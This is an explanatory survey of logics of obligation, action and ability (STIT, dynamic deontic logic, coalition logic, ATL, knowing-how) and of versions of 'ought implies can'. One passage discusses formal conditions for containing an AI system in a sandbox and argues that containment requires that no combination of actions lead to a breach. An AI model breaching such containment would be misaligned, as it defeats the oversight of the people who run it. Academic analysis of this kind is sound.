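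- Which choices are ideal at a moment does not depend on which history through it is the actual one.

⊙[i]φ is true if φ holds on every history in every ideal choice of i. This is Horty's definition for finitely many choices, with "ideal" in place of "optimal". In the cyclist example, one marks keeping left as ideal for each cyclist.

Van Berkel and Lyon also show how to turn such models into models with values while preserving validity. For a single moment, the value of a history can simply be the number of agents who make an ideal choice on it. Switching from a non-ideal choice to an ideal one then raises the value by 1 whatever the others do, so the optimal choices are exactly the ideal ones. In the cyclists' case, a history has value 2 if both keep left, 1 if they collide, and 0 if both keep right.

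These numbers don't measure how good the outcomes are, since a collision gets a higher number than a safe pass on the right. Any assignment that makes keeping left dominate keeping right must value the collision at least as highly as that safe pass, because keeping left causes a collision when Kai keeps right. Values can therefore reproduce the cyclists' legal duty, but only by recording how many people obey the law. This seems a good reason to state such duties directly.

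The value-free version has its own drawbacks. Like McNamara's system, which takes the demands on a person as given, it does not explain why a choice is ideal. It also treats all non-ideal choices alike. If Jade is going to break the law anyway, the model does not rank the ways to do so, although some are much more dangerous than others. Lyon and van Berkel leave conditional obligations, which would deal with such cases, to future work.

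A similar problem arises if a model uses only two values to rank histories, which van Berkel and Lyon warn against when the logic includes time. Suppose the history in which the man catches the plane to his aunt is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. After he misses the plane, only histories worth 0 remain, so no choice dominates another and he no longer has a duty to call her.

### Axioms, proofs and computing time

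An axiomatization is a list of axioms and rules from which formulas can be derived. It is sound if every derivable formula is valid, meaning true in all models, and complete if every valid formula is derivable. Lyon and van Berkel credit Yuko Murakami with a sound and complete axiomatization of the dominance ought in 2004, and with showing that the logic is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is valid. Murakami's argument uses the finite model property, which is that every formula that is not valid is false in some finite model. Van Berkel and Lyon built on these axioms to get a complete system that also has operators for past and future.

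Lyon and van Berkel's algorithm uses the value-free models and considers a single moment, whose histories they call worlds. To test a formula, the algorithm tries to construct a model in which the formula is false. For "ought implies can", the search amounts to this argument:

1. Suppose that ⊙[i]p is true and ◇[i]p is false.
2. Agent i has an ideal choice, so there is an ideal world z.
3. Since i cannot see to p, some world u in the same choice as z lacks p.
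4. Choices are ideal as a whole, so u is ideal too.
5. But ⊙[i]p requires p to be true at every ideal world, including u, which is a contradiction.

If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the record of the search is a proof. Otherwise, the algorithm constructs a finite counterexample from the failed search. For the claim that Yara ought to walk to Kai's, the counterexample is a model with four worlds, in one of which she arrives before noon without walking.

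The search could go on forever, because some rules keep adding worlds. Lyon and van Berkel show this with the formula ◇[1]p ∨ ◇[2]q for two agents who have at most two choices each. Their algorithm therefore checks for loops, and stops expanding a new world if that world has the same formulas as one it descends from. Only finitely many formulas can occur in a search, so every search ends.

A decidable logic can still take a long time to decide. Lyon and van Berkel cite 2008 results by Philippe Balbiani, Andreas Herzig and Nicolas Troquard for STIT logic without obligations. With one agent, the decision problem is NP-complete, like many scheduling problems. With several agents, it is NEXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time needed grows at least exponentially with the length of the formula. Lyon and van Berkel do not give the complexity of the logic with obligations, but it is at least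 as hard to decide. Any model without obligations becomes a model with them if one marks every choice as ideal, so an algorithm for the larger logic also solves the smaller one.

Lyon and van Berkel list decidability as an open question for several versions that add time. They also concede that logical methods may not suit decisions an agent must make quickly, and recommend them for tasks where people need to inspect the reasoning.

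## What changes when a logic of obligation names the actions themselves?

In a STIT model, a choice is only a set of histories. The hospital robot's choice to fetch the medicine is {h1, h2}, and the model doesn't mark it as the same kind of act as fetching medicine tomorrow. Written rules are mostly about kinds of act, such as smoking in a room or recording what one takes from a store. Dynamic logic, which computer scientists devised for reasoning about programs, has names for kinds of act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Logic* traces the propositional version to Fischer and Ladner in 1979.

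In dynamic logic, [a]φ means that φ holds after every run of action a, and ⟨a⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one run. The letter in the brackets now stands for an action, whereas in [i]φ it stands for an agent. While [i]φ describes the choice that i makes on a given history, [a]φ describes what would follow if somebody did a, and it is trivially true if a is impossible. In the delivery example, [fetch]"delivered" is false, even on the histories where the robot stays, because one run of fetch ends at a closed door.

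Simple actions combine into complex ones. Doing a and then b is written a;b, doing one or the other is a+b, doing both at once is a&b, and refraining from a is not-a.

### From sanctions to violations

Alan Ross Anderson supplied the link to obligation in 1958, before dynamic logic existed. He added to ordinary modal logic a constant V for a bad state of affairs, which he thought of as a sanction. He then defined "φ is obligatory" as □(¬φ → V), meaning that, necessarily, if φ fails, the sanction follows. Ju and van Eijck, in *To Do Something Else*, note that Kanger arrived at the same idea independently and that it goes back to Leibniz. Many offences go unpunished, so later authors usually treat V as a violation constant, true exactly when somebody has broken a norm. McNamara calls such a symbol a "deontic constant". His own constant, d, means "all the demands on Doe are met" and plays the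 role of ¬V.

Anderson's obligations apply to propositions. In 1988 the Dutch computer scientist John-Jules Meyer applied them to actions instead. As Meyer recounts in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, a retrospective from 2019, three definitions do the work:

- Fa = [a]V. Action a is forbidden if every run of a leads to a violation.
- Pa = ¬Fa, which amounts to ⟨a⟩¬V. Action a is permitted if some run of a avoids a violation.
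- Oa = F(not-a) = [not-a]V. Action a is obligatory if every way of not doing a leads to a violation.

Suppose that the robot must take a medicine from the store at once and record it afterwards, and that it has only these options:

| State | Action | Next state | V in the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | take | taken | false |
| start | wait | late | true |
| taken | record | recorded | false |
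| taken | leave | unrecorded | true |

At the start, the robot's only alternative to taking the medicine is to wait. Waiting leads to V, so [wait]V is true and taking the medicine is obligatory. Once the robot has the medicine, its only alternative to recording it is to leave. Leaving also leads to V, so recording is then obligatory.

Meyer handles the whole sequence with a negation rule, under which not-(a;b) is not-a + (a; not-b). The robot can fail to take and record either by not taking, or by taking and then not recording. Both failures end in V here, so O(take;record) is true at the start. In general, O(a;b) is equivalent to Oa ∧ [a]Ob. A choice a+b, however, is forbidden only if a and b are both forbidden. In the state "taken", "record or leave" is therefore permitted, even though leaving is forbidden.

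A language that can express the order of actions helps with contrary-to-duty obligations, which come into force when someone has violated another obligation. Meyer's version of Chisholm's puzzle has four sentences: you ought to go to the party; if you go, you ought to tell them you are coming; if you do not go, you ought not to tell them; you do not go. Meyer distinguishes versions in which the second act comes before, during or after the first. In each version, the first three sentences can be written without contradiction if each norm has its own violation constant. Dynamic logic cannot express the fourth sentence, because it has no way to state that anyone actually performs an action.

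### What counts as not doing something?

The robot has two options in each state, so refraining from one means doing the other. When there are more actions and several can happen at once, negation becomes the hardest part of the theory. Meyer interprets an action a as the set of all endless sequences of steps whose first step includes a, whatever else happens, and not-a as the set of those whose first step lacks a.

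On this reading every sequence that fits a;b also fits a, so a and a+(a;b) are the same action. If equal actions were interchangeable in formulas, Fa would imply F(a;b), even where b repairs the damage done by a. Meyer prevents this by evaluating V only at the end of the "significant" part of a sequence, the shortest beginning that guarantees the action has taken place. But this gives odd results for a + not-a. Every sequence fits that action, so the significant part is empty, and [a + not-a]φ means that φ is true now. If a and not-a each take a minute, a minute has passed after a and after not-a, but not after a + not-a.

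Ju and van Eijck point out that Meyer's semantics also loses information, because it ultimately reduces each action to pairs of a starting state and an end state. Suppose a leads from w1 to w2, b from w2 to w3, and c straight from w1 to w3. Doing c is one way of not doing a;b, but both actions yield the pair (w1, w3), so they are indistinguishable in the semantics. Jan Broersen proposed restricting not-a to transitions that some ordinary action can produce and a cannot. According to Ju and van Eijck, this separates a from not-a but still lets a;b overlap with not-a. Many later authors avoid the problem by allowing negation only on simple actions.

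Ju and van Eijck fix this by keeping the whole sequence of actions. They count two courses of action as different if neither is the beginning of the other. Doing b first is therefore different from a;b (a followed by b), but doing a is not, because the agent may still go on to do b. This seems the right account of refraining, but it means that a robot that takes the medicine and then does nothing has not yet done anything other than "take and record", so its inaction never violates the duty to do both unless that duty has a deadline.

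### Harm in the middle of a sequence

Meyer's definitions depend only on the state in which an action ends. P(a;b) is equivalent to ⟨a⟩Pb, so if opening the door is permitted once the president has been killed, then killing the president and then opening the door is also permitted. Ron van der Meyden pointed this out, and Ju and van Eijck add that, under these definitions, smoking in a room and then leaving may be permitted even when smoking there is not. They also claim that rescuing the injured and then calling an ambulance can be obligatory when rescuing them is not, but this example does not seem to count against Meyer, because his rule for sequences makes O(a;b) imply Oa.

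*The dynamic logic of permission* (van der Meyden 1990) removes the problem by marking each transition, rather than each state, as permitted (green) or forbidden (red). A sequence of transitions is green only if all of them are, and the killing is red whatever happens later.

Pucella and Weissman, in *Reasoning about Dynamic Policies*, illustrate the logic with Alice, who wants a file. She can download it, which is forbidden, or copy it from a disk, which is permitted. "Download or copy" is permitted in the sense that some green run gets her the file. It is not *freely* permitted, because that would require every run that gets her the file to be green. They then add operators for granting and revoking permissions in the middle of a formula, which reveals gaps between successive sets of rules. Suppose a university used to require students to complete their minor subject before the thesis defence,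 and now requires it before the preliminary exam. A student who takes the exam under the old rules and defends under the new ones never has to complete the minor.

Van der Meyden's logic covers only permission. To define obligation as well, Ju and van Eijck keep Meyer's bad states but count those reached during an action as well as at its end. An action is forbidden if every run of it passes through a bad state, and obligatory if every run of anything else does. If killing is forbidden, so is killing and then surrendering. Surrendering may still be permitted once the killing is done, but only because the state in which an action starts does not count. If it did, every action would be forbidden to an agent already in a bad state.

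Meyer's original definitions have a similar weakness. If the robot is late and V stays true whatever it does next, then recharging its battery is forbidden. Frank Dignum, Meyer and Roel Wieringa dealt with this in 1994 by comparing V before and after the action. Going from no violation to a violation is a deterioration, the reverse is an improvement, and an action that leaves V unchanged, such as recharging in this case, is indifferent. Some later systems replace V with a violation specification, which is a temporal-logic formula over the whole run.

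Marek Sergot and Robert Craven colour states and transitions green or red, and require that a green transition from a green state always lead to a green state. This requirement is reasonable if a red state is one in which somebody has broken a rule. It is too strict if "red" means only that things have gone badly, since a robot can do everything correctly and still leave a patient without medicine because a lift fails.

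### Ross's paradox and free choice

Ross's paradox, which Alf Ross described in 1941, is the inference from "post the letter" to "post it or burn it". It still arises when a logic of obligation names actions. Meyer's logic validates the inference for both obligation, Oa → O(a+b), and permission, Pa → P(a+b). Ju and van Eijck's logic keeps it for obligation, and they do not regard this as a problem. The inference is harder to accept for permission, because "you may post it or burn it" normally offers a choice between the two.

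The obvious repair is a strong permission, [a]¬V, which requires every run of a to avoid a violation. Krister Segerberg defined permission in much this way in 1980. A strong permission to do a+b is equivalent to having both a strong permission to do a and a strong permission to do b, as free choice requires. But a strong permission to do an action also covers doing it at the same time as any other action. If you may fire a gun, you may fire it while aiming at the president. Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa therefore attach a context to each permission, a set of actions under consideration, and leave "aiming at the president" out of it. This gives the right answer only if the author of the rule has thought of every exception in advance.

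*Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics* compares two definitions of a forbidden action and finds that both have implausible theorems. Under the first, an action is forbidden if every way of performing it leads to a violation, so firing a gun is not forbidden as long as there is one harmless way to do it. Under the second, an action is forbidden if at least one way of performing it leads to a violation, so driving is forbidden because some people drive through red lights.

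Another line of work, deontic action logic, applies permission and prohibition directly to an algebra of actions, without using V. In Segerberg's *A Deontic Logic of Action* (1982), an action is a set of possible outcomes, each either legal or illegal. An action is permitted if all its outcomes are legal, forbidden if all are illegal, and neither if they are mixed. Pablo Castro and Tom Maibaum developed the approach in 2009 for specifying fault-tolerant software. In their logic, an action is a set of events, and which events are permitted depends on the state. An action is strongly permitted if all its events are permitted and weakly permitted if at least one is. It is obligatory if it is strongly permitted and not doing it is not weakly permitted.

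Under Castro and Maibaum's definition, an action is obligatory only if it is strongly permitted, meaning that every way of doing it is permitted. This blocks Ross's inference from "post the letter" to "post it or burn it". If posting the letter is obligatory, burning it without posting it is not permitted, so "post it or burn it" is not strongly permitted and cannot be obligatory. But the same condition means that hardly anything will be obligatory unless the modeller excludes cases such as posting the letter while trespassing, which is also a way of posting it.

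STIT can avoid this problem. In *Free choice permission in STIT*, Van De Putte considers a waiter who tells Jane that she may take an apple or a pear. On this analysis, Jane may see to it that she takes an apple and no pear, and she may also see to it that she takes a pear and no apple. "May" means only that Jane has no duty to the contrary, in one of Horty's senses of duty. The permission therefore holds if she has one acceptable choice of each kind, and it does not cover every way of taking the fruit.

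### Combining names with choices

Van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, combines the two traditions in a Logic of Action and Norms. For each agent i and simple action a, the language has a constant that is true at a moment if i has just done a. The dynamic formula "every run of a by i leads to φ" can then be written as an ordinary modal formula, which is true if φ holds at every possible next moment at which i has done a. Each agent also has its own violation constant. Action a is obligatory for i if there is at least one possible next moment at which i has not done a, and i has violated a norm at every such moment.

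Two further axioms concern what agents can do. One is STIT's independence of agents, restated for named actions. The other requires that if an agent can violate a norm at the next moment, it can also avoid doing so. This rules out situations in which every option is a violation and ensures that an obligatory action is possible. The language also has an operator for the actual next moment, so it can express that somebody does not go to the party, which Meyer's logic could not.

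Van Berkel uses the system mainly to express norms that connect an action to a purpose. In the example of insider trading, the law does not forbid using non-public information or making a profit on the stock market, but it does forbid using the information to make the profit. In van Berkel's language, one can write that every next moment at which the trader has used the information and made a profit is a violation. This does not imply a prohibition on using the information or a prohibition on making a profit.

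The new category adds less for obligations. In van Berkel's hospital protocol, surgeons must use a prescribed scalpel for incisions. Under the formal definition, using the scalpel must guarantee the incision, and any next moment that lacks either the use or the incision is a violation. Since the use guarantees the incision, both are present exactly when the surgeon has used the scalpel. The obligation is therefore equivalent to a plain duty to use the scalpel, plus the fact that doing so produces an incision.

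The constants also show that STIT can imitate simple action names, as the delivery example did with the proposition "fetches". But STIT has no way to build complex actions from simple ones, so it has no counterpart of a;b or of the operator for repeating an action any number of times. A rule about a procedure, such as "disinfect, then cut", is easier to state and check in dynamic logic.

STIT works better when the means do not matter. "Agent i can see to φ" is ◇[i]φ, whatever actions are available. To express the same ability, van Berkel has to assume finitely many simple actions and write a long disjunction with one clause for each action i could perform. Dominance reasoning needs values as well as names. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale 2026) adds values to a logic of named actions and makes the action with the highest expected value obligatory.

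## What does it mean to say that an agent can do something?

The STIT formula for ability, ◇[i]φ, combines possibility with action. A simpler proposal uses possibility alone. "Susie can hit the bull's-eye" then means that she hits it in at least one possible world consistent with certain facts about her and her surroundings. Kenny (1976) raised two objections to this proposal in *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, and later logics of ability are attempts to answer them.

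### Kenny's objections

One objection to treating ability as possibility concerns the principle φ → ◇φ, that whatever is the case is possible. A hopeless darts player may hit the bull's-eye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. Kenny could not spell "seize" and had to guess, so half the time he spelled it correctly without being able to. The principle holds in any model in which each world is possible relative to itself. In the seminar notes *Week 1*, Mandelkern (2024) points out that this condition is hard to give up, because if the possible worlds are those that fit certain facts, the actual world is always one of them.

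The other objection concerns ◇(φ ∨ ψ) → (◇φ ∨ ◇ψ). Given a pack of cards, Kenny can pick out on request a card that is red or black, but he cannot pick out a red card on request, or a black one. This objection is more fundamental, because the principle holds whichever worlds count as possible. If "red or black" is true in some possible world, then "red" or "black" is true in that world. Kenny suggested separating possibility from action by writing "I can bring it about that φ" as ◇Dφ, with D for "bring it about that".

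Two more examples help to compare the logics. Kenny says that the President of the United States has the power to destroy Moscow, but no power to bring it about that Moscow is either destroyed or not destroyed. Someone who can learn to speak German by taking courses for three years cannot yet speak it.

### Ability as a guarantee

Mark Brown developed Kenny's suggestion in 1988. In his models, each world has a collection of sets of worlds. Each set corresponds to an action open to the agent and contains the worlds that may result from it. "The agent can bring about φ" is true if at least one of these sets contains only worlds where φ holds. The definition combines possibility (some set) with necessity (every world in it).

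Mandelkern (2024), in *Week 2*, shows that this answers both objections. A poor player's throw may hit or miss, so no available set contains only worlds where the throw hits, even if this throw happens to hit. In every world in the set for drawing a card, the card is red or black, but the set includes both red and black outcomes.

The STIT formula has the same two layers, since ◇[i]φ is true if at least one of i's choices guarantees φ. It therefore gives the same results for the darts and the cards. STIT can also express what the agent actually does, using [i]φ alone, while Brown's operator covers only what the agent could do. Under both Brown's operator and ◇[i], an agent can bring it about that Moscow is either destroyed or not, since any action guarantees this. Kenny denies that the agent has this ability. The deliberative stit fits his view, because the disjunction is already settled.

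In the card example, whether ◇[i]"red" is true depends on how the card is drawn. If a machine deals a random card when the agent presses a button, no choice guarantees red. But if the pack lies face down on a table and the agent may take any card, choosing the top card guarantees red if that card is red. The formula is then true, although the agent does not know which card to take. To agree with Kenny here, a logic must take account of what the agent knows.

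Dag Elgesem's logic, from *The modal logic of agency* (1997), does without a list of options. It has a function f that takes an agent i, a world w and a goal, and gives the worlds in which i exercises the ability that i has at w to reach that goal. There are two operators:

- Cᵢφ ("i is able to bring about φ") is true at w if f(i, w, φ) contains at least one world.
- Eᵢφ ("i brings about φ") is true at w if f(i, w, φ) contains w itself.

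If a dart hits by luck, "the dart hits" is true at w, but f may give no worlds for that goal, so φ → Cᵢφ fails. Eᵢφ → Cᵢφ does hold, because a set that contains w is not empty. In the card example, f can give some worlds for "red or black" and none for "red" or for "black". The logic also has an axiom that nobody can bring about a logical truth, as Kenny holds in the Moscow example. But f explains little, since a modeller could just as well stipulate that an agent can bring about "φ and ψ" without being able to bring about φ. Elgesem's logic suits abilities that one already knows about, while Brown's logic and STIT are better for working out abilities from options.

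### Ability in groups

Marc Pauly's coalition logic extends the idea of a guarantee to groups. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) describes its models. In each state, every agent chooses an action, and these actions together determine the next state. A coalition is any set of agents, including the empty set. The formula ⟨C⟩φ is true if coalition C has a joint action such that φ holds in the next state whatever the other agents do. In dynamic logic, the same brackets contain an action instead of a coalition.

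In coalition logic, the agents' actions together determine the next state, so no outcome depends on chance. A model of Kenny's cases therefore has to treat the wind or the shuffled pack as another agent. The thrower then has no action that guarantees a hit, and the person drawing can ensure "red or black" but cannot ensure either colour. Without the extra agent, each action of the person drawing would lead to exactly one state, so if they could ensure "red or black", they could also ensure one of the two colours. Coalition logic also cannot describe the lucky hit, because it has no operator for what actually happens next.

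In the delivery example, the coalitions have these abilities:

| Coalition | Can it ensure delivery? | Can it ensure that there is no delivery? |
|---|---|---|
| robot | no | yes, by staying |
| nurse | no | yes, by not holding the door |
| robot and nurse | yes, by fetching and holding the door | yes |
| nobody | no | no |

In STIT, too, ◇[robot]"delivered" is false and ◇[{robot, nurse}]"delivered" is true. The delivery on h1 is like Kenny's lucky hit. As in his other case, the robot can ensure by fetching that it either delivers the medicine or ends up at a closed door, but it cannot ensure either one. The joint ability follows from an axiom of coalition logic called superadditivity. If two coalitions with no members in common can ensure φ and ψ respectively, then together they can ensure both. The robot can ensure that it goes and the nurse can ensure that the door is open, which is all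 that delivery requires.

Wang adds an operator for inability, defined as ¬⟨C⟩φ, and studies its laws. For instance, if a coalition is unable to ensure something, so is every subset of it. A coalition may be unable to ensure a result even though its opponents cannot prevent it. In the coin-matching game, the first player cannot ensure a match, but the second cannot ensure a mismatch, because the side it must show depends on the first player's choice.

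*Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) uses the term "full inability" for a coalition that can ensure neither φ nor ¬φ. Each coin player alone is fully unable to determine whether the sides match, but the two together can ensure either result. The robot is not fully unable with respect to delivery, because it can prevent delivery.

Wang also suggests that containing an AI system might require full inability, meaning that the system can ensure neither a breach of its sandbox nor the absence of one. This seems to be the wrong requirement, because a system meets it only if a breach remains possible whatever the system does. A sandbox that makes a breach impossible would fail, since the system could then trivially ensure that there is none. Requiring only that the system be unable to ensure a breach is too weak, because it may still cause one by luck. Containment requires that no possible combination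 of actions lead to a breach.

*Inquisitive Action Logic* (Ciardelli 2026) formalises a different kind of power, the power to determine the answer to a question rather than to ensure that a proposition is true. An agent determines the answer to a question if the answer is open beforehand but each of the agent's actions would settle it. Suppose Alice moulds a clay animal while Bob, without looking, picks a colour to paint it. Alice determines the animal's shape and Bob its colour. Ciardelli's logic can express both this power and Brown's kind of ability, and he proves that the logic is decidable and has a complete axiomatization.

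By this definition, the robot determines whether it fetches, but not whether the medicine arrives, because fetching leaves that open. An agent may also be able to ensure each possible answer to a question without determining the answer. For example, someone whose options are to lay a coin heads up, lay it tails up or toss it can ensure either side, but does not determine which side shows, because tossing leaves that open.

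Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), devised by Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman, extends coalition logic to many steps. A strategy specifies what an agent does after each possible sequence of states. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ is true if the members of C have strategies that make ψ true on every path that can result, whatever the others do. Here ψ begins with a temporal operator such as X ("next") or F ("eventually").

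⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ means the same as ⟨C⟩φ, so ATL treats a single throw or draw just as coalition logic does, but the results can differ over several steps. Someone who keeps drawing from a pack of 52 cards without putting any back will have a red card by the 27th draw, since only 26 cards are black. So ⟨⟨i⟩⟩F"red" is true, although ⟨⟨i⟩⟩X"red" is false. The poor darts player cannot guarantee a hit by throwing repeatedly, because every throw could miss, however unlikely that becomes. ATL can also distinguish being able to speak German at the next step from being able to speak it eventually, after taking courses.

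### Knowing how

Suppose a safe has the two-digit code 37, and an agent who does not know the code gets one attempt. Entering 37 guarantees that the safe opens, so ◇[i]"open" and the corresponding formulas of coalition logic and ATL are true, even though nobody who needs the contents of the safe should rely on this agent.

A common solution is to require a uniform strategy, which prescribes the same action in all situations that the agent cannot tell apart. There are 100 such situations here, one for each code. In each situation, some action opens the safe, and the agent may even know this. But a uniform strategy requires a single action that opens the safe in all 100 situations, and no such action exists. The same requirement gives Kenny's answer about the pack lying face down, since no single card is red in every arrangement that the agent considers possible.

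*Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete* (Areces, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) studies a logic of knowing how that Yanjing Wang introduced in 2015. Kh(φ, ψ) means that the agent knows how to achieve ψ whenever φ holds. It is true if a single finite sequence of actions works from every state where φ holds, which means that the agent can complete the sequence whatever the outcome of each action, and always ends up in a state where ψ holds.

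For the safe, Kh("the code is 37", "open") is true, and so is the corresponding formula for every other code. But Kh("locked", "open") is false, because no single code opens the safe in every locked state. With unlimited attempts, entering every code from 00 to 99 would be a suitable plan, provided that entering more codes after the correct one does not lock the safe again. The plan cannot include "stop when the safe opens" or "enter the number on this note", because its steps may not depend on what the agent observes. The definition therefore excludes much ordinary know-how. A uniform strategy in ATL can include such steps, since it may prescribe different actions after different observations.

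Areces and colleagues prove that deciding whether a formula of this logic is true in at least one model is NP-complete, while checking whether it is true in a given model is PSPACE-complete. They call it "truly uncommon" for the second problem to be the potentially harder one. Their proof suggests that the first may be easier because one can construct a model in which Kh(φ, ψ) is true by inventing an action that leads straight from the φ-states to ψ-states. In a given model the actions are fixed, and the shortest plan that works may be very long.

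Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, argue that ordinary English uses "can" both with and without this requirement of knowledge. In one example, Lizzie is in a falling plane with 100 buttons in front of her. One turns on the autopilot and the others ignite the fuel, but she does not know which one is right. If the crew ask who can turn on the autopilot and Lizzie answers "I can!", they will rightly blame her when they learn that she doesn't know which button to press. But a bystander who knows the right button could truly say that she can do it and just has to press number seven.

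Knowledge is not enough for ability either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope but can still teach others. Many would say the instructor still knows how to ski. In the logic of Kh, the instructor does not know how, because no plan the instructor can carry out leads down the slope.

### Does success show ability?

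A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racket still has a *general* ability to serve. A player standing at the service line with a racket and ball also has the *specific* ability to serve now. The formulas in this section express specific abilities, because they concern the options in one situation. Mandelkern and colleagues analyse a general ability as having the specific ability in enough normal situations. How many are enough depends on the task, so a basketball player may have the general ability to make a very hard shot despite missing it half the time.

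One lucky hit does not show that a darts player has a general ability to hit the bull's-eye, but philosophers disagree about whether it shows that the player was able to hit it *on that throw*. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, argues that it does, because it sounds incoherent to say that a player might try to hit the bull's-eye and succeed, but can't hit it.

His main argument is about probability. Suppose Susie throws wildly and hits the bull's-eye about once in a thousand throws. It is natural to say that there is a 0.1% chance that she will be able to hit it on her next throw. If ability required control, that chance would have to be zero, because she has no chance of hitting it in a controlled way.

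People who answer "0.1%" might be estimating the chance that Susie *will* hit the bull's-eye. Mandelkern (2024), in *Probabilities, Free Will*, tests this explanation with an example in which a coach is choosing one of five players to take a free throw. Ginger, one of the five, makes 10% of her attempts. The chance that she *can* make this one seems to be 10%, which is her chance of success if she tries. The chance that she *will* make it is lower, since the coach may pick somebody else.

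This fits the theory in *Agentive Modals*, which says that someone can do φ if trying one of the actions practically available to them would result in their doing φ. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan write that saying "I can" assures listeners that the action is within the speaker's control. But if Susie tries to hit the bull's-eye and does, their theory implies that she could, provided that what she tried counts as available. The theory also restores Kenny's other principle for specific abilities. If Leo can draw a red or a black card right now, either he can draw a red one or he can draw a black one, though there may be no fact about which. Kenny's claim that Leo can do neither would then be a mistake, which people make because they cannot confidently say that he can draw a red card or that he can draw a black one.

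The word "can't" is also a problem for logics that define ability as a guarantee. Suppose you are about to draw a card at random and will win if it is a club. No action guarantees a win, so "I can't win" is true on Brown's account, even though you have a one in four chance of winning. This is a serious objection if the account is meant to describe English. It is safer to read the formula ¬◇[i]φ as "i cannot *ensure* φ".

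*Ability, control, and chance* argues that "able" has a weaker and a stronger sense, and that only the stronger one requires control, which depends on what the agent knows. This seems the best way to reconcile Mandelkern's evidence with Kenny's. If the nurse holds the door with probability 0.4, there is a 40% chance that the robot can deliver the medicine in the weaker sense. In the stronger sense it cannot do so, even when it succeeds, unless it knows beforehand that the door will be open.

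## Does "ought" imply "can"?

Horty's definition makes "ought" imply "can", because an agent ought to see to φ only if one of its choices guarantees φ. People usually credit this principle to Immanuel Kant, but a Roman legal maxim already held that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. "Can" may mean anything from bare possibility to full control, and philosophers who accept the principle disagree about which of these a duty requires.

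### Ten versions of the principle

Van Berkel and Lyon formalise ten versions of "ought implies can" in *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*. They write ⊗ᵢφ for "it ought to be the case for agent i that φ", which does not yet require i to bring φ about. Each version has the form "if ⊗ᵢφ, then …", and the table gives the part after "then". The last column applies it to the delivery example, with the robot as i and "delivered" as φ.

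| "Ought" implies | Condition | Does a duty that the medicine be delivered satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| logical possibility | ¬⊗ᵢ¬φ | yes, if the robot has no contrary duty |
| actual possibility | ◇φ | yes |
| ability | ◇[i]φ | no |
| violability | ◇¬φ | yes |
| refrainability | ◇[i]¬[i]φ | yes |
| opportunity | ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ | yes |
| ability and opportunity | ◇[i]φ ∧ ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ | no |
| control | ◇[i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ | no |
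| "normatively can" | ⊗ᵢ◇φ | yes |
| "normatively able" | ⊗ᵢ◇[i]φ | only if what is ideal may lie outside the present moment |

Delivery is possible but beyond the robot's ability. The robot can therefore have a duty that the medicine arrive if "ought" requires only actual possibility, but not if it requires ability.

If "can" means logical possibility, the principle that "ought" implies "can" only rules out contradictory duties. If it means actual possibility, the principle also rules out a duty to open a window while tied to a chair. Both versions are weak because they don't rule out a duty to bring about a lunar eclipse, which is possible but nobody's duty. In Horty's logic, "ought" implies "can" in the sense of ability. This version still permits duties to bring about what is already settled, and violability, the requirement that a duty can be violated, is meant to exclude those.

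Van Berkel and Lyon present refrainability as stronger than violability because it requires that the agent, and not just a gust of wind, be able to cause the failure. With the Chellas stit, however, not seeing to φ already counts as refraining, so the two formulas are equivalent, and both hold even when only the wind could cause the failure. Control does exclude that case, since it requires a choice that guarantees ¬φ, but it seems too strong. A night watchman can prevent a burglary by staying at his post, but he cannot ensure one by leaving, because there may be no burglar. If duties required control, he would have no duty to prevent burglaries.

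The requirement that an agent be able *not* to do its duty also needs its own justification. In *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation*, Elzein finds little reason to accept it, even if "ought" implies "can".

The last two versions weaken the principle in another way, following a suggestion by Jaakko Hintikka. They require only that it *ought* to be possible for the agent to do its duty.

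### Which versions go together?

Van Berkel and Lyon's "endorsement principle" describes which versions commit a person to which others. Their models mark some worlds as ideal for each agent, as in the value-free logic of choices, but an ideal world need not belong to the present moment. Conditions on the ideal worlds then make more and more versions valid:

- If each agent has at least one ideal world, its duties cannot contradict each other, so logical possibility holds.
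- If all ideal worlds also belong to the present moment, actual possibility holds, because φ is true at an ideal world that can still come about.
- If, in addition, at least one of the agent's choices consists entirely of ideal worlds, ability holds, because that choice guarantees φ.

Anyone who accepts the ability version must therefore accept actual and logical possibility as well, but not the other way round.

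"Normatively able" is independent of all three. Suppose φ holds at every ideal world, but at one of them only by luck, because the agent's choice there could also have led to a world without φ. The agent's duties are consistent, but it cannot ensure φ at that ideal world. Conversely, if an agent has no ideal worlds, everything is obligatory for it, including contradictions. "Normatively able" then holds trivially, but logical possibility fails.

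The principle is less informative about the stronger versions. To make violability and the four versions after it valid, van Berkel and Lyon replace the "ought" in them. In most of them they use the deliberative ought, which requires that φ can fail. For control they use a stronger one, which requires that the agent can ensure that φ fails. Violability is then true by definition, and control needs no more conditions on the models than ability does. They concede that replacing the "ought" may look ad hoc. It also means that someone who accepts ability need not accept control for every duty, such as the watchman's, which isn't of the strong deliberative kind.

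### Arguments for the principle

One defence appeals to the fairness of blame. *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) reconstructs it from two premises. The first is that people are not to blame for failing to do what they cannot do. The second is that if people ought to do something, they would be to blame for not doing it. If both premises are true, anything a person ought to do is something they can do.

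Henne and colleagues reject the first premise for people who are to blame for being unable. The second is also doubtful if duties depend on the facts and not on what the agent knows. In Cohen's *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, Robert is about to press a lift button that, unknown to him, will set off a deadly explosion. In the objective sense he ought not to press it, but he is hardly to blame if he does, even though he is able to refrain.

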